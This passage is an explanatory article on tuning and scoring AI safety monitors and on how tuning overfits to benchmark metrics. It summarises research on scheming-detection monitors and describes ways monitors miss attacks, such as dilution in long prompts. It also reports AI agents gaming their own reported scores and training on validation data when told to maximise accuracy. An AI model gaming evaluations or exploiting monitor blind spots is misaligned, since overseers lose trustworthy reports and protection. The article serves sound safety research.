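# Overfitting safety monitors to the metrics used to tune them

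## What is a safety monitor, and how is it tuned and scored?

A safety monitor is a system that reads an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and scores how dangerous or suspicious they are. AI companies use monitors to catch people who misuse a model, for instance to plan a cyberattack or work towards a biological weapon. Monitors also catch misconduct by the model itself when it works as an agent, running commands and operating software with little supervision. Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests, but current training methods are not robust enough to make monitors unnecessary, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues argue in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes the monitors Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models.

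Developers rarely get a monitor right the first time, so they write or train many versions, score each one with a fixed measure on a fixed set of labelled examples, and keep the version that scores highest. This score is called the tuning score. Overfitting is a gain in the tuning score that does not carry over to new cases. It is easy to overlook in a monitor because an attack that the monitor misses raises no alarm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". The quote refers to tests of AI models, but a claim that a monitor catches 95% of attacks also depends on the quality of the test behind it.

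### What monitors read

The simplest monitor to build is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper et al., 2026) defines a monitor as this pair, a model and a prompt. Its monitor is meant to detect scheming, in which an AI agent covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The monitor reads the user's messages, the agent's commands and the results that came back. It does not see the agent's private reasoning, because that can be illegible or a poor guide to what the agent is really doing. It then writes a short explanation and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a variant that runs on Anthropic's own traffic. It appends a short instruction after each of the model's replies, and the same model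 assesses the conversation it has just had. This takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the text.

A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 4, described in *AprielGuard* (2025), has 12 billion parameters and processes images as well as text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3Guard series on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, according to *TRACE* (2026). Some guard models also return a category of harm.

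A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the long list of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. In the linear version that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products to get one number per token, and averages these numbers over all the tokens in the prompt. A standard function then converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. Because the language model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) estimates that it uses roughly a millionth of the computation that a separate language-model monitor needs.

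Companies often chain monitors together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The probe can flag exchanges readily because a false alarm at that stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

### From a score to an alarm

A score becomes an alarm when it passes a threshold. The alarm may block a reply, call in a costlier monitor or put the transcript in a queue for a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold catches more danger and also flags more harmless cases, so a monitor needs two error rates. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, give the usual formulas:

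- miss rate = dangerous cases not flagged ÷ all dangerous cases
- false positive rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

Neither the miss rate nor the false alarm rate alone shows how good a monitor is. For example, a monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. When Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors, the ones that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates.

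Choosing a threshold requires a judgement about how much each kind of error matters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for one of its classifiers so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that look like attacks.

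The false positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless cases the developers use. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the same safeguards wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those from GPQA, a set of much harder science questions.

### Why false alarms dominate

Suppose an AI company has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are dangerous, and a monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous ones with a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 90 dangerous transcripts and 9,999 harmless ones (1% of 999,900). A reviewer who opens a flagged transcript therefore has less than a 1% chance of finding a dangerous one.

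In general, if a fraction p of cases is dangerous, the monitor catches a fraction d of them and its false positive rate is f, then the share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When danger is rare, f decides nearly everything:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Real cases flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
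| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

If the monitor caught all 100 dangerous transcripts and its false positive rate stayed at 1%, the last column would only rise from 0.9% to 1.0%. Developers who rely on human review therefore care most about how many dangerous transcripts a monitor catches at a very low false positive rate.

A review at Anthropic shows how much traffic a monitor may have to screen. Constantin reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had left its bioweapon classifiers off for contractors' traffic for eleven months. It afterwards ran a prompted model over the human side of about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, roughly one for every 110,000 exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming, in which people attack a system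 to test it. Many of the flagged transcripts presumably did contain high-risk text but posed no real threat. Staff could still read all 1,197, whereas if the monitor had flagged 1% of exchanges, they would have had 1.3 million to read.

Too many alarms also wear people down. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests and over time stop paying close attention to them. Those are permission prompts rather than alarms from a monitor, but a reviewer who finds nothing in a hundred flagged transcripts in a row is in much the same position.

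### Scoring across thresholds

To compare monitors without choosing a single threshold, developers draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of dangerous cases caught against the false positive rate at each threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

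AUROC gives equal weight to all false positive rates, including ones that nobody would tolerate. For example, two hypothetical monitors could both have an AUROC of 0.90. Monitor A catches 80% of dangerous cases with no false alarms, and its catch rate then rises linearly to 100% as its false positive rate rises to 100%. Monitor B's catch rate rises linearly from 0% to 100% as its false positive rate rises from 0% to 20%. At a false positive rate of 1%, A catches about 80% of dangerous cases, while B catches 5%.

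Partial AUROC deals with this by measuring the area over low false positive rates only. Storf and colleagues use the range from 0 to 20% and divide by its width, so that a perfect monitor scores 1.0 and a random one 0.1. On that scale A scores 0.82 and B 0.50. A 20% cut-off is still generous, since it would allow about 200,000 false alarms in the million-transcript example. The region below 1%, where a working monitor would have to operate, makes up only a twentieth of the range. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, puts more weight on the low end by plotting false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. Storf and colleagues considered and rejected a logarithmic measure, partly because it becomes noisy in small samples. The tuning score is thus already a compromise between what developers want to know and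 what they can measure with a few thousand cases.

### The tuning loop

Developers normally divide their labelled examples in three. They fit the monitor on the training set, choose between versions on the validation set, and estimate the chosen version's performance on the test set. The work in between goes roughly like this:

1. Write a prompt, or train a classifier.
2. Run it on the validation set and compute the tuning score.
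3. Read the cases it got wrong and look for a pattern.
4. Revise the prompt, the training data or the design to fix those errors.
5. Score the new version, keep the best one so far, and go back to step 3.

Storf and colleagues began with 15 prompts on each of three language models. In one arm, they refined prompts by hand over three rounds. In each round, they studied misclassified transcripts, borrowed reasoning from other monitors that had classified those transcripts correctly, wrote five variations of the prompt, and kept the one with the highest partial AUROC on a validation set. In another arm, they used a prompt optimizer, software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to raise its score on a dataset. People who build probes use a similar process, but they adjust numbers instead of words. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version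 with the lowest error on the validation data.

Adaptive reuse means choosing the next version of a monitor based on earlier scores on the same data. Each round carries a little information about those examples into the monitor. This applies to prompts as much as to trained classifiers, because choosing the wording fits the prompt to the data even if the underlying model stays the same. A test set gives a fair estimate only if nobody uses it to make choices. Storf and colleagues tuned their monitors on 2,000 synthetic transcripts and tested them on a separate set of 7,500 from agents working in real software environments, where automatic checks confirmed whether an agent had carried out its secret harmful task.

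### Three causes of a misleading score

In an invented example, a monitor misses 5% of dangerous cases in the data its developers tuned it on, and 25% in use. Further tests could show what caused the 20-point difference. The developers first collect fresh cases from the same source and label them in the same way, and the miss rate is 8%. Those 3 points were due to lucky selection. Next they correct the labels so that "dangerous" means what they actually want to catch, and the miss rate rises to 12%. Those 4 points came from a gap between the label and the goal. The remaining 13 points appear only when the monitor is run on cases from real users. They are due to distribution shift, a difference between the cases a monitor was tuned on and those it is later used on. Each cause calls for a different remedy, though with real data the split would depend somewhat on the order of the tests.

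Lucky selection happens because any finite dataset favours some versions of a monitor by chance, so the top-scoring version probably owes part of its lead to luck. With 200 dangerous cases, a version that misses 5% and one that misses 8% differ by six transcripts. Adding more cases from the same source reduces this error.

They do not help when a measure or label differs from the real goal. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, while discussing monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, as *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In monitoring, the goal is to catch danger, and the measure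 is usually agreement with a set of labels. These labels often come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs and makes errors of its own. Zhang and colleagues report that, at a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags. This figure measures agreement with the classifier, so a harmful conversation that both systems miss does not lower it.

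*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. As a monitor's tuning score rises, its detection would stay flat under the weak form and fall under the strong form.

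Some writers define Goodhart's law more broadly. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises. The "regressional" mechanism covers any imperfect correlation between measure and goal, so it includes luck. The "extremal" mechanism, in which optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the correlation holds, is close to distribution shift. Under this broader definition, nearly every misleading score is a case of Goodhart's law. The narrower definition is more useful here, because a developer who attributes every misleading score to Goodhart's law still does not know whether to collect more data, relabel the old data or look for a different kind of data.

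Distribution shift can greatly increase a monitor's error rate. With one fixed threshold, the linear probe in the Gemini work missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of attacks in very long ones. The averaging step explains much of this difference. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 tokens contributes 1/9,000 of the average, and harmless code contributes the rest. A set of short prompts would not reveal this problem, however large the set or accurate its labels.

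A monitor can end up "gaming" its evaluation without any motive, because developers select for whatever raises the score. Suppose that the model that wrote the dangerous transcripts in a synthetic dataset tended to give its scripts odd names. One draft prompt happens to mention odd file names and scores a little higher, so the developers keep it and build the next drafts on it. Odd names have become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in this dataset without being a sign of danger. Storf and colleagues suspected something similar when they inspected their most heavily tuned prompts. Probes can also rely on surface wording. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) could fail when a prompt described an unethical request in ethical language, such as "responsible money laundering". Intent is involved only when a human attacker or a scheming agent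 looks for the monitor's mistakes.

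## Why does picking the best-scoring monitor overstate how good it is?

Suppose developers write fifteen prompts for a monitor, each of which would catch exactly 80% of dangerous cases in the long run. They score all fifteen on the same 200 dangerous examples, using a threshold they set beforehand. The scores will still differ because 200 examples are only a sample. Each score has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 0.028. If the prompts make independent errors, the highest of the fifteen scores will average 1.74 standard errors above the true rate, or about 0.85. Developers who pick that prompt would then report a miss rate of about 15% for a monitor that misses 20%. With 1,000 equally good prompts, the top score would average about 0.89, for a reported miss rate of about 11%.

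Each score is unbiased on its own, but the developers introduce bias when they pick one because it is high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a term that *The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026) applies to prompt selection. Scoring the winning prompt on a fresh set of 200 dangerous examples would remove the bias. The prompt would again score 0.80 on average, because nobody chose it for its score on those examples.

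A monitor with an inflated score can still be a good choice. Here all fifteen prompts are equally good, so the developers lose nothing by picking the lucky one, though they will underestimate how much it misses. If one prompt truly caught 90% and the others 80%, it would usually win, and its score would be close to its true catch rate. The bias is largest when the candidates are close in quality, which is common late in tuning, after the easy improvements. Occasionally, developers also end up picking a worse candidate. Lennart Schneider, Bernd Bischl and Matthias Feurer reanalysed a large body of automated tuning runs in 2025 and found that the harm was usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the tuned settings did worse on new data than the defaults.

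### Versions fixed in advance

Fifteen prompts for the same language model rarely have independent errors in their scores. If the sample happens to contain many blatant attacks, all fifteen scores rise together. Picking the highest score adds upward bias only through the part of the error that differs between prompts. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75 it halves, and the best of fifteen prompts scores about 0.825 instead of 0.85. The shared error can still make the score wrong, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

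Real classifiers share many of their errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared models proposed for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, and found that they agreed far more often than their accuracy alone would imply. Accounting for this agreement let the researchers guarantee scores accurate to within one percentage point for about four times as many models as a carefully optimised standard bound allows. Agreement was also high among the models that two large automated searches produced for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Prompts that paraphrase one another probably agree at least as much, and prompts running on different language models probably agree less.

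A more cautious guarantee holds whatever the correlations are. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions, starts from a standard result for k classifiers chosen without using the n scored examples. The probability that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of an error that large for one classifier, and multiplying by k gives the bound for all of them. Setting the bound to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40k) / 2n). With 200 examples, that is 0.13 for 15 versions, 0.16 for 1,000 and 0.21 for a million. Because ε depends on the number of versions only through its logarithm, developers can compare a great many with a modest increase in the error bound, provided they write all of them before scoring any.

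### When each version depends on earlier scores

Developers who follow the tuning loop write new versions as they go, so from the second round on, each new prompt already reflects the examples that will be used to grade it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe a simulation that David Freedman published in 1983. Freedman generated data in which no variable was related to the outcome, kept the variables that looked significant, and fitted a regression to them on the same data. The regression showed significant relationships even though none existed.

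Blum and Hardt give a construction that shows how much damage adaptive reuse can do in the worst case. Someone who knows nothing about the task wants a high score on n hidden yes-or-no labels and can submit guesses and see how they score:

1. Generate k random classifiers, each of which labels every example by a coin flip.
2. Submit them all and note their scores.
3. Throw away those that got fewer than half the labels right.
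4. Label each example by a majority vote of the rest.

Only the last step is adaptive, because the vote depends on the earlier scores. With 4,000 hidden labels, each surviving classifier is right on about 50.6% of them on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The table compares the vote's expected score with that of the best single random classifier. The true accuracy is 50% in every case.

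| Random classifiers submitted | Score of the best single one | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52% | 52% |
| 400 | 52% | 57% |
| 4,000 | 53% | 71% |

Blum and Hardt ran this attack with 12,000 labels, of which only 4,000 counted towards the score. The final vote kept improving on those 4,000 but stayed at chance on the other 8,000.

If developers test k versions fixed in advance on n examples, the error grows like √(log k / n), so going from 10 versions to 10,000 doubles it. The error grows faster, like √(k / n), if an attacker takes a majority vote of k classifiers, so the attacker needs only four times as many classifiers to double it.

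*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) points out that the coin-flip construction resembles ensembling, the ordinary practice of combining several models. A developer who keeps the ten best-scoring prompts and averages their suspicion scores is taking the same steps. Unlike coin flips, real prompts have some skill at detecting danger, so averaging may improve the tuning score through both better detection and overfitting, and the developer can't tell from that score how much comes from each. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that worst-case overfitting is less severe when a task has many possible labels. Most monitors lack this protection because they have only two labels, dangerous and harmless.

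Hardt and Recht limit how far a monitor's score can be off by counting the monitors a developer could produce. On n examples, the number of errors can take only n + 1 values, so a developer who follows a fixed procedure has at most n + 1 ways to continue after each round. After k rounds there are at most (n + 1)^k possible monitors. That list does not depend on which examples the developer drew, so the guarantee for versions fixed in advance applies to it. For twenty rounds on 1,000 examples, the maximum error in the score is about 0.27, compared with 0.06 for twenty versions written beforehand.

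### Why reuse often does less harm in practice

Popular benchmarks have remained useful despite years of tuning, which suggests that tuning usually does less harm than the worst case. Hardt and Recht describe how researchers checked this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the original procedures and retesting many models. All the models did substantially worse on the new images, but those that had done better on the old test set also did better on the new one, even though the newer models had had more time to adapt to the old one. This suggests that the drop came mostly from small differences between the datasets, a form of distribution shift, and that adaptive reuse contributed little. The result is only partly reassuring for someone building a monitor, because the models kept their ranking but their error rates rose, and a developer needs accurate error rates to decide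 how many human reviewers to hire.

Results from competitions are similar. On Kaggle, a website that hosts them, entrants see their scores on a public part of the test data during the contest, and a separate private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt examined one contest, on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The leading entries did slightly worse on the public part than on the private part, the reverse of overfitting, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

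Part of the explanation is that competing models make similar errors. Blum and Hardt also suggest that people learn very little about the individual examples if they check a score only to see whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best. (Blum and Hardt turned this idea into an algorithm for running leaderboards, one of the safeguards examined later.) People who adjust their approach after every small change in the score lose this protection.

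### How much can a short prompt overfit?

Dwork and colleagues give a more general version of the same idea. Suppose that everything the developers took from the validation set fits into b bits. Then at most 2^b different monitors could have come out of the process, and one can treat them as a list fixed in advance, however adaptive the search was. With 95% probability, the error of the final score is then at most

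√((b·ln 2 + ln 40) / 2n)

This is called a description-length bound, and it looks promising for prompted monitors because a prompt is a short text. A vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens needs 17 bits per token, so a 128-token prompt takes 2,176 bits. The second column of the table shows the resulting limit on the error.

| Validation examples | 17 bits per token | 3 bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
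| 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

With 1,000 examples, the bound is useless because a monitor that scores 0.90 could still have a true value of 0.03. With 100,000 it becomes informative, but a miss rate depends only on the examples of dangerous behaviour, and few developers have that many.

The bound is so loose because it treats every 128-token string, including gibberish, as equally likely. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest using a tighter bound for prompts to which a language model assigns higher probability, though they leave open how to construct a suitable model. The third column shows the result if such a model, fixed before anyone saw the validation data, could encode the prompt at an illustrative 3 bits per token. Even then, 1,000 examples would leave a wide margin.

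The bound depends on how much information came from the validation set, not on the size of the monitor. A probe may have thousands of weights, but they are learned from the training set. When Kramár and colleagues picked the best of 100 random starting points for a probe design, they used less than 7 bits of information from the validation data. With 1,000 validation examples, that choice would add at most about 0.06 to the error. Changing the design after seeing the scores would use more information from the validation data.

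### AI agents as tuners

AI agents now do much of the work of tuning models, and they can run hundreds of experiments. Bertran and colleagues at Amazon used them to test whether successful tuning really does need little information from the validation set. Agents are better experimental subjects than people for this because researchers can start a new one that has no memory of the earlier search.

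They gave an "explorer" agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, a training set and starter code. The explorer repeatedly changed the code, trained a model, and received its score on a validation set whose examples it could not see. The researchers used a holdout set, which the agent never had access to, to estimate performance independently. They did this for eight tasks, including classifying images, predicting income from census records and training a small language model. Whenever the explorer set a new record, another agent described its method in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh "reproducer" agent then tried to rebuild the model from only that description and the training data.

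Under these conditions, Bertran and colleagues saw no overfitting. Validation and holdout scores moved together on all eight tasks. For 38 of the 41 records, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation score or beat it, even when the description they received was only 32 tokens long. With a blank description, they did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt. In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model beat its previous best, and it still found models that were as good or slightly better. These results suggest that the agents' progress came from broad choices, such as the type of model and the learning rate, and hardly at all from details of the validation examples.

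The researchers then tried to make the agents overfit by telling them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs" and letting them open the validation examples and labels. For five of the eight tasks, they also shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, and for two of those five they added wrong labels, which reward memorising. The agents soon found that training on the validation data raised the score most. Some fine-tuned their models on it, others mixed it into the training set, and on two tasks they switched to training only on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the holdout score.

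If those gains came from the particular validation examples, a fresh agent without access to the examples should be unable to reproduce the gains. Bertran and colleagues tested for this by giving such an agent, the reproducer, a 128-token description of each checkpoint. They raised a flag if the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's.

| | Reproduction failed | Reproduction succeeded |
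|---|---|---|
| Validation–holdout gap above 10% | 38 | 0 |
| Gap of 10% or less | 6 | 58 |

The test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints (100% sensitivity) and correctly passed 58 of the other 64 (91% specificity). In the runs shown in the paper, the reproducers' results followed the holdout score, which stalled or fell while the explorer's validation score kept rising.

These are good results for a test that needs no holdout data, but the cheating was crude. Training on the answers produces large gains that can't be transferred through a short description. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the test would detect a gain of two or three points from a long series of small choices, and a checkpoint with a gap of 9% counted as honest. The 102 checkpoints also came from a small number of runs on eight tasks, and checkpoints from the same run tend to be similar, so the 100%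 is less certain than it would be with 38 independent cases.

Other work on AI agents has found larger problems even when the agents weren't told to cheat. *MLE-bench* is a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions used to test agents. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), earlier experiments showed that agents would win medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they could choose their final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to agents gaming the scores they report for themselves, and to the use of one validation set for both searching and final selection. Ordinary bugs in the scoring code can also inflate the results. The 9 to 13 points probably overstate the harm, because choosing a submission by its test score and then grading it on the same test also favors lucky submissions.

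*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) also finds validation scores unreliable. The scores predicted test performance with only 72.2% accuracy, which the paper attributes to both distribution shift and overfitting. It is hard to tell from the size of a gap between validation and test scores how much each contributes. *FML-bench* (2026), which compares the search strategies of research agents, treats a larger improvement on validation data than on test data as a sign of overfitting, but a harder test set could produce the same pattern.

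The difference from the Amazon results may be due to who controls the scoring. Bertran and colleagues kept the validation set hidden from the agents and computed the scores themselves. In a competition, an agent often has to split the data and write its own scoring code, which gives it many more ways to overestimate its results. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) raises the related possibility that the loss from choosing by validation score might grow more with the number of different validation methods among an agent's submissions than with the number of submissions. The paper did not test this, and its comparison of possible remedies, such as strict rules for validation, had too little statistical power for firm conclusions. It still seems sensible for a company that lets an agent tune its monitors to keep both the labels and the scoring code where the agent cannot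 edit them.

### Choosing prompts on reused examples

Li and Long's experiments are closer to how people tune a prompted monitor, because the language model stays fixed and only the prompt changes. Li and Long prove that when someone picks the best of M prompts on n reused examples, the expected overstatement is at most √(ln M / 2n), and that in the worst case this limit can be improved by no more than a constant factor. Each round of editing raises the limit. Choosing among four edits three times in a row gives the same limit as choosing among all 64 combinations at once.

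To measure the effect in practice, they used Banking77, a dataset of customer questions to an online bank that a model must sort into 77 categories. They made 64 prompt "recipes" by combining four sets of instructions, four ways of choosing worked examples and four ways of arranging them. They picked the recipe with the fewest errors on a small validation set and compared its error rate there with its error rate on a separate holdout set. They repeated this 400 times for each validation set size, with two language models.

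| Validation questions | Mean gap, Qwen2.5-7B | Mean gap, GPT-4.1-mini | Theoretical limit on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.057 | 0.052 | 0.361 |
| 64 | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.180 |
| 256 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.090 |

The gap shrank about as fast as the theory predicts, but it was six to eleven times smaller than the limit. The gap for a single selection could be larger, and with 64 questions it exceeded about 0.07 one time in twenty. The last row is less certain than it looks because all 400 repetitions used the same 256 questions, which were the whole pool. Li and Long also chose the instructions, the selection method and the arrangement one after another on the same 64 questions. The final gap was 0.015 for Qwen and 0.019 for GPT-4.1-mini, slightly less than when they compared all 64 recipes at once. Adaptive choice did not widen the gap here, though three rounds with four options each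 gave it little opportunity to do so.

One of their experiments showed no effect. The task was deliberately easy, with made-up labels, and every recipe scored perfectly on both the validation and holdout sets, so selection could not favor a recipe that had just been lucky. In a harder version, with nonsense words as labels, some recipes copied two, four or eight validation examples and their answers into the prompt. The more examples a recipe copied, the better it did on the validation set and the worse it did on the holdout set. A developer could easily make this mistake with a monitor by pasting a transcript that the monitor got wrong into the prompt as an example.

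Li and Long also consider developers who choose the examples they report on. If a pipeline can pick the scored examples from a much larger pool after seeing the results, it can score perfectly with a bad prompt, and no correction based on sample sizes alone can fix this. Something similar can happen when developers check the labels of only the transcripts their monitor got wrong and drop the doubtful ones. Each deletion may be reasonable, but together they raise the score.

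### From benchmarks to monitors

The arithmetic of lucky selection applies directly to monitors, because it requires only that the score be an average over independent cases, and a miss rate at a fixed threshold is such an average. The worst-case results also apply. But we can only infer from other kinds of work that tuning a monitor usually does far less damage than the theory allows. None of the eight tasks in the Amazon study involved monitoring. The closest were judging whether film reviews are positive and training a model to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Several features of monitoring could make overfitting worse.

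Dangerous examples are scarce, and they are often variations on the same scenario. Suppose the 200 dangerous transcripts from the opening example are ten variations on each of twenty scenarios, and a prompt always catches either all ten variations or none. The developers then have only twenty independent cases. The best of the fifteen prompts would score about 0.94 on average, with a true value of 0.80. Real variations are less uniform, so its average score would be somewhere between 0.85 and 0.94. Li and Long prove a similar point about prompts that draw many passages from one document, where the passages together count as evidence more like a single passage.

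Scores that concentrate on low false positive rates also depend on a small number of harmless transcripts. With 1,000 harmless transcripts, a false positive rate of 1% means ten false alarms. If a prompt happens to lower the suspicion scores of three or four of those ten, the monitor can use a lower threshold at the same false positive rate. It will then catch more dangerous transcripts and look like a better monitor.

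The reproduction test would also be of little use for many prompted monitors. A 100-token monitor prompt already fits within the 128-token limit for descriptions, so a fresh agent could copy it word for word and get the same lucky score. The test is better suited to probes and guard models, where the description covers the training method and the agent has to train the classifier again.

Finally, people who tune monitors usually read the cases that the monitor got wrong. In the Amazon experiments where the agents overfitted, they could open every validation example, whereas in the experiments where they didn't, they saw only scores. A developer who reads twenty transcripts the monitor missed and adds a sentence to the prompt about each doesn't intend to cheat, but has used far more information from the validation set than a score would reveal.

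## What happens when monitor prompts are tuned harder?

Storf and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on this question. They tuned prompted monitors lightly and heavily on synthetic transcripts, then scored them on agents working in real software environments. Picking the best of 15 prompts gave most of the improvement that any method achieved, and the researchers concluded that further tuning leads to overfitting. The study gives good evidence for a plateau but weaker evidence for overfitting, and its best monitor came from one of the heavier methods.

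### Synthetic transcripts and real sandboxes

AI agents rarely scheme unprompted, so the researchers used language models to write two datasets of 1,000 transcripts each, half scheming and half harmless. For STRIDE, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a whole transcript in one go, including the user's requests and the output of the agent's commands. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated its realism, and Gemini revised it until the rating reached 7 out of 10. For Gloom, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as the agent while another simulated the agent's computer. Gloom transcripts are about five times as long, with a median of roughly 22,000 tokens against 4,500. Their misconduct is usually spread over several steps, whereas in STRIDE it tends to be limited to a few commands.

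In early realism checks, Claude sometimes flagged the misconduct itself as unrealistic, and Gemini removed it in response. This would have left harmless transcripts labeled "scheming", so the researchers had to instruct both models to leave the misconduct alone.

Filtering the data can inflate the tuning score. A filter that discards "scheming" transcripts in which it detects no scheming is performing the same task as the monitor. If it misses the same cases as the monitor, those cases never enter the dataset. Storf and colleagues therefore gave the filter the agent's secret instructions, so that it only had to check whether the agent had followed them. This keeps well-hidden misconduct in the dataset, but it can't add kinds of misconduct that the models never wrote.

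For the test set, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out ordinary tasks in five kinds of sandbox. Some agents also had a secret harmful assignment, such as leaking data or weakening a security control, and a program checked whether they had completed it. The researchers dropped the runs where the agent did not complete this assignment, about 49% of them, because they could not reliably tell whether the agent had tried and failed or had ignored it. The test scores therefore cover only successful sabotage, by agents that were following instructions rather than pursuing their own aims.

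The monitor's answer format, chosen early on, mattered more than any of the tuning that followed. When a monitor running on Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer only yes or no, its partial AUROC was 0.27. Averaging five answers raised it to about 0.50, and having the monitor give a single score from 1 to 10 instead raised it to about 0.91. A yes-or-no monitor has only one threshold, so developers cannot make it stricter to reduce false alarms.

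### Light and heavy tuning compared

Six language models each wrote two of the 15 prompts after reading a definition of scheming, and the researchers wrote the other three. They ran all 15 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and kept the prompt-model combination with the highest partial AUROC on each synthetic dataset.

The heavier methods started either from a winner of this sweep or from a single sentence asking for a suspicion score. In each round of human refinement, the researchers tried five variations of the prompt, which expressed a new corrective instruction at different strengths, from a gentle hint to a strict rule. They also used two prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA keeps a varied pool of candidate prompts and has a language model diagnose the monitor's mistakes and rewrite the prompt. MIPROv2 generates many instructions and worked examples and searches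 for the best combination.

| Prompt | Tuned on | Test partial AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | nothing | 0.735 |
| Winner of the sweep | Gloom | 0.853 |
| Winner of the sweep | STRIDE | 0.866 |
| Single sentence, then human refinement | Gloom | 0.895 |
| Winner of a sweep, then one round of human refinement | transcripts like the test set | 0.81 |

The sweep's scores are slightly uncertain. The paper's appendix gives both 0.863 and 0.889 for the prompts chosen this way, with no explanation for the difference. That difference is about as large as some of the disputed gains.

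Light tuning worked. On STRIDE, the worst, median and best of the 15 prompts kept the same order on the test set. On Gloom, the median prompt did better than the best one, but their error bars overlapped. Invented transcripts therefore resemble real agents' behaviour enough to help developers choose a prompt. When the researchers tuned a winning prompt from the sweep harder, its test score usually stayed level or fell. The exception was human refinement on STRIDE, which produced a statistically significant gain.

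### Each fix causes new errors

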